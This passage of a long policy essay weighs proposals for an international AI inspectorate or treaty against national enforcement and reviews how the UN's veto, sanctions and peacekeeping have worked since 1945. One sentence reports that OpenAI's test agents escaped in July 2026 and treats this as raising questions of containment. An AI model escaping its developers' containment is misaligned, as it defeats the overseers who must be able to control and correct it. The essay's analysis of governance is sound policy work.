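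Treating China as a rival makes Amodei's last step harder to reach. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay a Cold War playbook and, as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

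A mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, supports this criticism. In one scenario, the leading country pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The second country stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how each side weighs victory against disaster, but it suggests that sharing evidence of danger with Beijing might achieve more than another round of chip controls.

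The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a less demanding arrangement, in which the US and China would share selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. It argues that, for now, identical commitments by the two countries matter far less than each country's skill at building AI safely. The arrangement would require little trust between the governments, but it would include no rules to enforce.

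### Rules made by the strong

All these plans invite the complaint that the strong would write the rules for everyone else. Critics of Amodei's plan make this complaint about the AI companies, and Il Foglio calls the plan a cartel of the largest American firms. A company that volunteers for costly evaluation gains an advantage once the state imposes the same cost on competitors, who may be less able to bear it. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit.

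Anthropic can reply that it accepted evaluators and a delay before any law required them. The delay does not seem to have alarmed investors, since WSOC-TV reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be a good one, depending largely on who writes it and whether the evaluators are free to publish their findings. A plan that begins with American companies gives other countries little say in either.

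Mallaby's proposal is more open to the objection that powerful states would exempt themselves. An AI version of the NPT that let the United States and China keep advanced AI and deny it to those they distrusted would repeat the treaty's division between states that may have the technology and states that may not. It would also lack the disarmament promise that made the NPT easier to accept.

On paper, the 2025 draft is fairer than the NPT because the United States and China, which have the most to give up, would also have to stop training frontier models. But these two founders would have more power than other members in running the agreement. They could amend it without any other member's consent. Other members could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but the Executive Council would not have to adopt their proposals. The technical body would pass all its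 inspection data to Washington and Beijing, and military data centres might face lighter inspection than commercial ones.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council as quicker and more flexible, and they would let it admit other powerful states later. Their argument about speed is sound, but each new member would also gain a veto, which it could use to block a finding against itself.

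## The case for leaving enforcement to national governments

Neither an inspectorate nor a pact between the leading powers could work without the United States, whose government rejects any global authority over AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the White House science office said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios argued that AI governance "must be local" because countries have different needs. He said that international efforts were often either purely symbolic or required countries to give up self-determination. In his view, policies built around speculative risks protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as an example of the harm caution can do, saying the world had left this source of abundance unused for decades.

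The position also suits American business. The United States leads the AI industry, so it has an interest in keeping other governments from writing the industry's rules. In the same speech, Kratsios promoted a programme for exporting American AI and said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms live abroad.

The United States is willing to discuss AI with other countries but opposes global regulation of it. It signed the summit's Delhi Declaration alongside China and the EU, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes, after declining to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris. But in September Kratsios told the UN Security Council that such dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. President Trump told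 Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

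Other opponents of a central enforcement body have reasons that do not depend on American interests. They doubt that inspections would work, that treaties stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, that a leading state would gain from an agreement, and that anyone could safely hold so much power.

### Too diffuse to inspect

Grossi's doubts about an "IAEA for AI" carry weight because he has run the IAEA. At the *UN Town Hall*, a debate between candidates for Secretary-General on 23 July 2026, a moderator asked him about rules for autonomous weapons. Grossi answered that development of the leading models is spread across jurisdictions, which makes a top-down approach "extremely difficult". Asked about verification, he said that a system like the nuclear one "would be an illusion".

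Grossi explained that the IAEA relies on accounting for physical material. Its inspectors compare the nuclear material a plant should hold with what they measure, and a shortfall may mean that someone has diverted some. Copying an AI model leaves no shortfall, because the original is still there. Grossi would instead bring governments and AI developers together to agree on rules of behaviour, such as keeping a human involved in decisions.

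Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and that it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

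Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's standing, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This makes it harder to say when a violation is dangerous enough to punish. They accept that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but in 2025 they considered the idea ambiguous and unproven.

Supporters of inspection reply that AI can be widely used without being widely trained. Belfield argued in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because no university or start-up could pay for a frontier training run. How well this answers Grossi depends on the compute threshold governments set. A high threshold would cover a few companies, while one as low as the draft superintelligence treaty's would already cover dozens of models. Rules on autonomous weapons,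 which Grossi had been asked about, would be harder to check than either threshold, because inspectors would have to examine the software inside each weapon.

Many scholars share the doubts about copying the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, finds that most discussions of the IAEA model stress its limits, and that several propose combining parts of different institutions. But it argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Mauricio Baker, whose work is included in the review, concludes that checking compliance with AI rules might become no harder than the nuclear checks that succeeded, provided that governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

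### The nuclear record

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Five recognised states had them when governments ratified the NPT, and four more have acquired them since. According to the article, most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them. Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and similar doubts now make nuclear weapons attractive in South Korea and Japan. On this view, an AI treaty would restrain only governments that had already decided to hold back.

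This plausibly explains why allies held back, but it does less to explain why many countries without an American guarantee also gave up the bomb, although most of them could not have built one anyway. Three of the four newcomers, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the NPT. Their arsenals show that the treaty could not stop countries outside it, but not how much it restrained its members. Judging that requires the fuller history of non-proliferation.

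Even if American power was the main check on the spread of nuclear weapons, it might do much less to control AI. A promise of protection could replace a bomb because countries wanted one mainly for protection. They want AI for medicine, business and research as well, and an alliance supplies none of these. The Free Beacon article itself says that Washington cannot provide the right guarantees for an AI version of the NPT. It also argues that controls come too late, because Chinese hackers have already used a program built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. That is a strong argument against trying to recall existing models, but a limit on training would apply to future ones.

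### Losing a lead and exposing secrets

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins overall, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. A government that believes this would see a limit on training as a bad deal even if every country obeyed it, because the leading country would give up the most.

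Others argue for speed on strategic grounds. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on AI systems that could match people at most tasks, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the uncertain period before such systems arrive, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that racing itself is the danger, because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. A country can stay ahead of its rivals and still suffer an accident with its own AI. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being open with one another, and the collection's editors suggest that competition may make them less so.

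Inspections could also expose secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Outsiders can usually tell a warship from a merchant ship, and nuclear technology is confined to a small part of the economy, with visible facilities. But civilian and military AI can look identical and run throughout an economy. To tell them apart, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and how armed forces use the systems. A rival could use that knowledge to find military weaknesses or copy commercial technology.

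Some checks would reveal much less. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the chip's work, so the check could confirm compliance with a training limit without revealing a company's methods, but it could not show whether a permitted model had a military purpose. Secrecy may also protect less than governments hope. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the wartime American bomb project and concluded that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even under similar security.

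### The danger of a strong enforcer

Kratsios warned in New Delhi that policies made in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". One can make this argument without sharing his government's wider views. An organisation able to coerce the United States or China would need a power that neither could resist, such as being able to switch off their chips. It would also need to know a lot about who was using computing power and for what. The draft superintelligence treaty would also have officials monitor individual AI researchers. Anyone who took control of such an organisation could use these powers against political opponents or commercial rivals, and there would be no stronger body to stop them.

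Supporters of an agency can answer that power over AI is likely to become concentrated anyway. At the meeting where Kratsios spoke, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that no single nation or actor should dominate the technology, Yeni Şafak reports. The American order that took Anthropic's most capable model offline showed that national enforcement also gives some officials great power. Belfield thinks that a frontier project shared by the United States and its allies would be harder to misuse than one owned by a single state or company, because the governments would watch one another.

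The objection from liberty applies far more to some designs than to others. An agency that published findings and left penalties to its members would have little power to abuse, while one that could disable any data centre in the world would be dangerous even with good rules. The same design can hardly be both too weak to enforce rules and powerful enough to threaten liberty, though critics sometimes make both charges. The UN itself is closer to the weak kind, because a permanent member can veto any attempt by the Security Council to coerce it.

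### If checking became cheap

Several of these objections would weaken if governments could check AI easily. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. If inspectors could confirm, without seeing any code, that a data centre was not training a forbidden model, Grossi's main objection and the fear of exposing secrets would both be much weaker.

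A government that expected to win the race would still lose its lead. Cheap checks would also make an enforcement body more dangerous, because it could watch more people's computing. Better evidence would not guarantee a penalty either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*, Grossi recalled that the Security Council had once agreed on resolutions against the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. He said that consensus "is gone" and that he did not expect it to return for a long time. He thought the Council could still reach agreements case by case, as it did when Russia and China abstained on a peace plan for Gaza.

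### Why the UN's own advisers held back

The UN Secretary-General asked an advisory body to consider several ideas, including a new international AI agency. The body's 39 members came from 33 countries and, according to the United Nations, served in a personal capacity. In their 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, they wrote that "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency".

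The advisers were concentrating on near-term risks and knew that large international institutions are hard to build. They also thought the IAEA was a limited model for governing AI. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, many of them under state control, while AI has a very wide range of uses and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the advisers expected AI weapons to be neither. They proposed lighter institutions instead, including an international scientific panel, regular policy discussions, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office within the UN.

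The advisers limited their conclusion with the word "currently". If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they wrote, states might need an institution with the power to verify and enforce. They suggested possible triggers: the prospect of AI that nobody could control or contain; systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state; and signs of superintelligence, which they did not see in the AI of 2024. They also warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, a response might come too late.

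The advisers did not say who would decide that a trigger had occurred. The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 raised the question of containment. That month Chesterman and Hall, who had worked on the advisory body, called for an agency, though not one that could punish governments. The 2024 report is therefore weak support for permanently leaving enforcement to national governments.

### What national governments would do instead

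Kratsios prefers to update existing laws for each industry and use of AI, within a national framework that Congress would write. A regulator of medical devices, for instance, would oversee medical AI. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) also calls for clear federal rules, to preserve the American lead and limit the spread of dangerous technology. National law has the courts and police that international bodies lack. Belfield adds that a government could stop a company that broke the rules on frontier training from accumulating advanced chips.

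But a government can repeal its own rules without asking anyone. Belfield's 2024 paper cited an American executive order that used the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. National law also does little to protect people abroad if the country hosting a dangerous developer chooses not to regulate it.

Voluntary arrangements fill part of the gap. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States had worked with frontier companies on testing new models and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws. His office is also backing industry-led standards for AI agents. AbdulRasheed Hussain, a Nigerian policy analyst, told Legit.ng that without binding standards, the most powerful actors might ignore voluntary frameworks.

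National AI institutes could share the testing of AI models. In 2024 Belfield listed ten countries and the EU as members of an international network of such institutes. The list included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. With shared testing, smaller countries would not have to rely entirely on what a developer says about its own model. Belfield sees the network as a step towards an international agency, but opponents of an agency could keep the network without creating one.

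Export controls offer more direct pressure. Horowitz and Kahn think these controls can delay other countries from getting a technology but cannot keep it from them permanently, because the controls give those countries a reason to develop substitutes. The Trump administration has used export controls selectively. It repealed an earlier framework that Kratsios said had put partners such as India in a second tier, and it now promotes exports of American AI to friendly countries.

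Vaynman and Volpe propose a small "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring distinct hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to a valuable market. These measures would help governments judge one another's arsenals but would not limit how capable the AI became.

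Governments can also enforce technical standards. Horowitz and Kahn cite the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a better model than the IAEA. According to *Governing AI for Humanity*, governments enforce ICAO's safety and security standards by restricting access to their markets, so an airline that wants to fly abroad has a strong reason to comply. The same report also cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money-laundering. It has no treaty basis, but its members review one another's performance, and falling short damages the reputations of countries and companies.

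ICAO is a UN agency, so this alternative keeps an international body for setting standards and leaves the penalties to national governments. It could put pressure even on American AI companies, since most of their users live abroad. The governments of several large markets could agree to bar any model that had not passed agreed tests, with or without the US government's approval. But this would affect only companies that wanted to sell in those markets. A developer could still train a dangerous model and keep it for its own research, or supply it only to its own country's armed forces.

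## What made the United Nations work after 1945

Whether the UN has worked depends on the standard used, although proposals for a UN-style AI body assume that it has. The UN has lasted 81 years, and no permanent member of the Security Council has left it. Its predecessor, the League of Nations, opened in 1920 without the United States, lost Germany and Japan in the 1930s, expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and failed to prevent the Second World War.

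The great powers have not fought another world war since 1945, though Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea. The UN may deserve little of the credit for this. UN missions have helped end many smaller wars and failed badly in others. The UN has done worst at compelling governments to obey, which is the ability that matters most for AI rules. The Security Council has compelled governments only a few times, and never a permanent member.

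### How the great powers got their veto

Almost every member of the League of Nations had a veto, because most Council and Assembly decisions needed the agreement of every member present, including the state whose conduct was in question. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) counts up to 15 veto holders in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. Japan used its veto to block a resolution condemning its 1931 invasion of Manchuria.

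The League's founding treaty also committed members to defend one another's territory. American senators feared that this would drag the country into foreign wars, and the treaty fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. The commitment proved empty when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and the League recommended sanctions but no military action. Because the United States never joined, an aggressor under League sanctions could still trade with the world's largest economy.

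President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the next organisation to rest on four "policemen": the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China. The State Department official Leo Pasvolsky had started planning for it in 1939. By the end of 1943 his team had drafted a plan with a small council, a veto for the four powers, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court, so a text was ready when the war created an opening for a new organisation. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar look for lessons for AI agreements and conclude that the United States and Britain did most of the work, and did it before the founding conference met.

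In the autumn of 1944 the four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. They all accepted a veto but disagreed about whether a great power could use it in a dispute it was involved in. The American, British and Chinese governments thought it should have to abstain. The American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946) compared letting it vote to letting a man accused of a crime vote on his own guilt. The Soviet Union would not agree to abstain. As the only communist great power, it could expect to lose most votes, and Stalin still resented its expulsion from the League of Nations.

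Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed at Yalta in February 1945 to the compromise now in the Charter, under which a party to a dispute abstains only from votes on a peaceful settlement. According to *The Making of the United Nations*, the Americans had already offered this compromise at Dumbarton Oaks, and the Soviets had rejected it. Roosevelt had his own reasons to accept it, having worried aloud in January that the Council might take up a dispute between the United States and Mexico without an American vote.

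When about fifty delegations met in San Francisco in April 1945, the smaller states attacked the veto. Herbert Evatt of Australia proposed requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. He could accept a veto over military action, since the great powers would do the fighting, but not over discussion. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister claimed the right to veto discussion, and dropped the claim only after an American envoy raised it with Stalin in Moscow.

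The great powers made few other concessions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the conference that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and he ripped up a copy as he spoke. The committee then approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

James shows that American politicians wanted the veto just as much as Stalin did, although popular accounts often blame it on him. President Truman wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. It approved the Charter, which included one, by 89 votes to 2. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that some veto was close to inevitable, whereas James stresses that the details could have turned out very differently. France, for example, at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat. But James also accepts that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, the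 Soviet Union and Britain, so the disagreement is mostly about who else received one.

If the permanent members of the Security Council could no longer veto penalties against themselves, less would change than critics hope, because other states would still have to carry out any order, and a war against a great power could be worse than whatever provoked it. But permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies, which has often stopped the Council from dealing with wars in which no great power was fighting. The founders of an AI agency could let the United States and China block penalties against themselves but not against anyone else.

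### The army that never came into being

The founders wanted the Security Council to be able to use military force. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members were to sign agreements to provide troops, bases and rights of passage, and Article 45 required them to keep air-force units ready for emergencies. The chiefs of staff of the five permanent members would form a Military Staff Committee to direct these forces under the Council's authority.

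In February 1946, the Security Council asked its Military Staff Committee for a plan for UN forces. According to Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, the committee reported in April 1947 that it agreed on 25 of 41 proposed articles, but it had split over what each country should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted all five permanent members to supply forces of equal size and composition, because unequal ones might favour its Western rivals. The other four permanent members wanted "comparable" contributions, in which one country might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. The Soviet Union also feared that UN forces stationed at overseas bases would encircle it.

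In 1961 the minister Edward Heath told the British Parliament that the plan had made no progress since 1946–48 (Hansard, 1961). When the Cold War ended, Russia became the plan's keenest supporter among the permanent members, but the United States and Britain held back. During the Gulf War, the United States opposed putting allied forces under the Military Staff Committee. This suggests that rivalry between the blocs was only part of the problem, and that governments also disliked handing over command of their troops.

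The Charter left the hardest part of enforcement, the supply of armed forces, to later agreements that the Security Council was to negotiate "as soon as possible". Once the organisation existed, the governments that had to supply the forces had no pressing reason to conclude those agreements. If an AI treaty created inspectors at once but postponed the penalties, governments might likewise never agree on them.

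Levin counts three operations, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, in which the Council instead authorised groups of willing states to fight. In each, the participating states or their alliance kept command.

### Enforcement from Korea to Ukraine

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because the Nationalist government on Taiwan, rather than the Communist government in Beijing, held China's seat. With no Soviet delegate there to veto them, the Council passed resolutions recommending that members help South Korea and place their forces under American command. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began using the veto again.

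The American-led UN force drove the North Korean invaders back, but when it advanced into North Korea, China entered the war and its troops fought the Americans. The 1953 armistice left the border near where it had been before the invasion. The UN had defeated the invasion, but it could act only because the Soviet Union, in a mistake no permanent member has repeated, was boycotting the Security Council and did not veto the intervention.

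The United States sponsored the "Uniting for Peace" resolution to get around further vetoes, and the General Assembly passed it in November 1950. The resolution allows the Assembly to recommend economic or military measures when a veto blocks the Security Council.

Two crises in autumn 1956 showed how much the General Assembly's recommendations depend on other pressure. Britain and France, alongside Israel, attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and vetoed the Security Council's attempts to stop them. The Assembly called for a ceasefire, and the British and French withdrew, largely because the United States refused to support the falling pound until they did. In the same weeks, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Assembly condemned the Soviet action, but the Soviet Union did not depend on American money, and its troops stayed.

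Rhodesia was the first country on which the Security Council imposed mandatory economic sanctions. Its white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. Britain regarded Rhodesia as a colony in rebellion and itself brought the matter to the Council, so no permanent member had a reason to shield it. In 1966 the Council authorised the British navy to stop oil tankers bound for the port of Beira, and banned key exports from Rhodesia. It extended the ban to nearly all trade in 1968.

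South Africa and Portugal, which then ruled Mozambique, kept Rhodesia's trade routes open. From 1971 until 1977 the United States imported Rhodesian chrome under an act of Congress, in breach of the sanctions. The minority government gave way only at the end of 1979, after years of guerrilla war and after Portugal's departure from Mozambique had closed Rhodesia's easiest route to the sea. Sanctions made it harder for the government to hold out, but they took 13 years, even though Rhodesia was small and landlocked and had almost no allies.

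The UN's response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait is the closest it has come to the system its founders planned. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990. The Security Council demanded withdrawal the same day and imposed a trade embargo within the week. In November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army by the end of February.

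The Security Council was able to authorise force against Iraq in 1990 because of several conditions that rarely coincide. Iraq had openly annexed Kuwait, and it had lost Soviet protection because the Soviet Union wanted good relations with the United States. The United States had both the necessary forces and a strong interest in the region's oil. A disputed AI training run would be much harder to recognise as a violation than Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was.

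The 2011 intervention in Libya damaged the agreement that had allowed the Council to act over Kuwait. In March of that year the Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. The NATO campaign helped rebels overthrow the government. Russia and China complained that the campaign had gone well beyond the mandate, and they soon began vetoing resolutions on the war in Syria.

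After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly, a procedural step that Russia could not veto. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. The vote helped to establish that most governments regarded the invasion as illegal, but Russia ignored the demand. The United States, the EU and their allies imposed heavy sanctions on their own authority rather than the UN's and armed Ukraine, while China, India and many other countries went on trading with Russia.

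Since 2022 the Assembly has also met after every veto to debate it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that recent vetoes have blocked calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and for an end to the war that followed the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. The debates make a permanent member explain its veto in public but cannot overturn it.

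The Council still reaches many decisions, though fewer each year. It adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and only 27 had the support of all 15 members, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Vetoes also fell in 2025, to their lowest level since 2021, but this doesn't necessarily mean that members agreed more, because the threat of a veto can keep a proposal from reaching a vote. According to a United Nations summary of a General Assembly debate, Myanmar's delegate complained that such "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on a conflict that had killed 8,000 people since 2021.

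### Peacekeeping by consent

The UN came to help end wars through peacekeeping, which its Charter never mentions. Peacekeepers are soldiers, police and civilians whom member states lend to the UN, usually after a ceasefire and with the consent of the parties. They watch the front lines, investigate alleged violations and help to disarm fighters. Traditionally, they could use force only in self-defence, but many later missions may also use it to protect civilians.

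Unarmed UN observers began monitoring truces in 1948. The General Assembly created the first armed peacekeeping force in 1956, to stand between the armies after the Suez crisis. Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, joked that peacekeeping belonged to "Chapter Six and a Half" of the Charter, between the chapters on peaceful settlement and enforcement. The International Court of Justice later confirmed that the UN had an implied power to conduct peacekeeping operations.

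According to *The Evolution of Local-Level UN Peacekeeping*, the UN had no more than five missions in the field in most years of the Cold War, and they mainly monitored ceasefires between countries. After 1990 it sent larger missions into civil wars, where they also organised elections and trained police. By July 2024 it had 11 missions. None of the seven countries contributing the most personnel was then on the Security Council, so the states that authorised the missions were mostly not the ones whose soldiers were at risk.

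UN peacekeepers were present in Rwanda during the genocide of 1994 and at Srebrenica in Bosnia in 1995, and in both places they notoriously failed to stop mass murder. These two cases are weak evidence of how missions do on average. Comparing wars with and without peacekeepers could also mislead, because if the UN sent missions mainly to places where peace was already likely, the missions would look effective even if they achieved nothing.

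Researchers have tried several ways round this problem:

- Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) compared how long peace lasted after civil wars with and without peacekeepers. Fortna found that peacekeepers tended to go to the harder cases. After allowing for this, she estimated that they cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.
- Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, matched conflicts that received a UN mission with similar ones that did not. Missions that arrived after the fighting had ended made peace last longer. Those that arrived during a war had no detectable effect on when it ended.
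- Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, used monthly figures from African civil wars between 1991 and 2008. In their model, raising the number of UN troops from none to 8,000 cut the expected number of civilians killed from 106 a month to fewer than 2.
- Ruggeri, Dorussen and Gizelis (2017), in *Winning the Peace Locally*, compared places inside the same countries. Local fighting ended sooner where peacekeepers deployed, even in modest numbers, but it was less clear that they prevented new outbreaks.

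The estimate for civilian deaths is probably the least secure of these numbers. Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis in 2014, to which the three researchers replied, and no model can show exactly what would have happened in a war without the troops. The general direction of the results is more convincing because it recurs across different methods and outcomes. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviewed the quantitative research and considered it largely settled whether peacekeeping works. It called for research into which kinds of mission work best, and under what conditions.

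Håvard Hegre and two colleagues estimated the combined effect in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019) by simulating the years 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. They calculated that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two-thirds less major armed conflict than with no peacekeeping, and 150,000 fewer deaths. These figures depend on the effects of past missions carrying over to a much larger programme.

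The political scientist Séverine Autesserre is more critical, arguing that the UN concentrates on national leaders and elections and neglects the local disputes that keep wars going. Dorn and Collins (2020) reply in *Peacekeeping Works* that most large missions also deal with local leaders and that the UN has helped to end civil wars. Both can be right, since a mission may reduce killing without removing the causes of a war. Peacekeepers also cannot help where the parties or the permanent members do not want them. The National reported that Rafael Grossi, a candidate for Secretary-General, told an audience in London in May 2026 that the UN was "absent" from the handling of the wars in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine.

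The evidence on peacekeeping is encouraging for inspections under an AI agreement. Two armies may both want a ceasefire to last and still return to war because each suspects the other of preparing an attack. Neutral observers can reassure both sides and tell an accident from a deliberate breach. Inspectors could do something similar for governments that want to keep an AI agreement but fear that others are cheating. The research is much less encouraging about controlling a government that does not want the agreement. It also comes mostly from civil wars in poorer countries, and the UN has never sent peacekeepers to police a great power on its own territory.

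### Four explanations

The consent of the great powers explains more of this record than any other cause, but American power, nuclear weapons and the UN's reputation each explain parts of it that consent does not.

**Great-power consent.** The veto made membership safe for the strongest states, which explains why they joined and why none has left. It also explains why the Council could act over Kuwait and Rhodesia, where no permanent member blocked it, but not over Hungary or Ukraine. The Council was able to act over Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting it and so did not cast a veto. But the need for consent does not explain why permanent members agree at some times and not at others. It also cannot explain the absence of war between them, since they were bitterly opposed for most of the period.

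**American power.** In 1945 the United States had the world's largest economy and navy, and for four years it alone had nuclear weapons. American officials wrote most of the Charter, American commanders led the wars in Korea and Kuwait, and American financial pressure got Britain and France out of Egypt. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that the winner of a great war has reason to accept rules, because institutions can preserve its advantages after its relative power declines. To persuade weaker states to join, the winner has to accept limits on its own conduct, so that they need not fear domination or abandonment.

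This theory fits the Western alliance and the economic institutions of the 1940s better than it fits the UN. The Soviet Union joined the UN without accepting American leadership, and it used its veto far more than any other member in the early decades. American power also does not explain why the UN survived after the United States lost control of it. Dozens of former colonies joined from the late 1950s onwards, and by the 1970s the United States was regularly outvoted in the General Assembly.

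Ikenberry's argument suggests that a leading country might accept limits on AI only if it believed both that its lead would shrink anyway and that rules made now would protect it later. A government that expected its lead to grow would have less reason to bargain.

Nuclear deterrence explains the absence of another world war better than the UN does. Fear of nuclear war gave American and Soviet leaders an overwhelming reason to avoid fighting each other directly, even when they supported opposite sides in smaller wars. It also reinforces the veto, since few governments would risk nuclear war to enforce a UN resolution.

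Deterrence cannot explain how the UN began. Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and few of them knew about the bomb. Deterrence was also incomplete. China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army against American forces in Korea even though the United States had hundreds. We have only one post-war history, so it is hard to separate the bomb's effect from other influences, such as the memory of two world wars. An AI agency could not rely on the same fear unless governments came to see an AI disaster as being as certain to destroy them as nuclear war.

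Governments that could act alone still ask for the Security Council's approval. *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (Voeten 2005) argues that approval reassures other countries that a powerful state is not exploiting its strength, because rival powers have had the chance to object. Voeten doubts that governments seek approval because they think the Council is fair or follows the law consistently. The Council's legitimacy therefore depends partly on the veto, which also often stops it from acting.

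The Iraq war of 2003 tests this argument. The United States and Britain sought a resolution authorising an invasion, failed to get one and invaded anyway. Concern for legitimacy did not stop them, but the lack of approval made allies and money harder to find. The invasion also harmed the Council. *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* warns that unlawful conduct by permanent members can undermine the Council's authority.

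Many governments have thought poorly of the Security Council. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, examined what states said about it in General Assembly debates and found far more criticism than praise. Most of the criticism was about unfair procedures. Yet these governments have stayed in the UN, which suggests that an institution can last a long time even if its members accept it only grudgingly.

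The UN survived partly because it adapted. It invented peacekeeping, found a way for the General Assembly to act when the Security Council was blocked, and came to accept that a permanent member's abstention did not block a decision. It enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15 in 1965 and moved China's seat from the Nationalists to the Communist government in 1971. None of these changes took the veto from a state that held it. Any amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, and Britain and France still have the vetoes they received in 1945, although the economies of India, Japan and Germany are now comparable to theirs or larger. If the founders of an AI agency gave today's leading AI powers a veto, those states would probably keep it even after others overtook them.

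## Why atomic control failed in 1946 and non-proliferation later took hold

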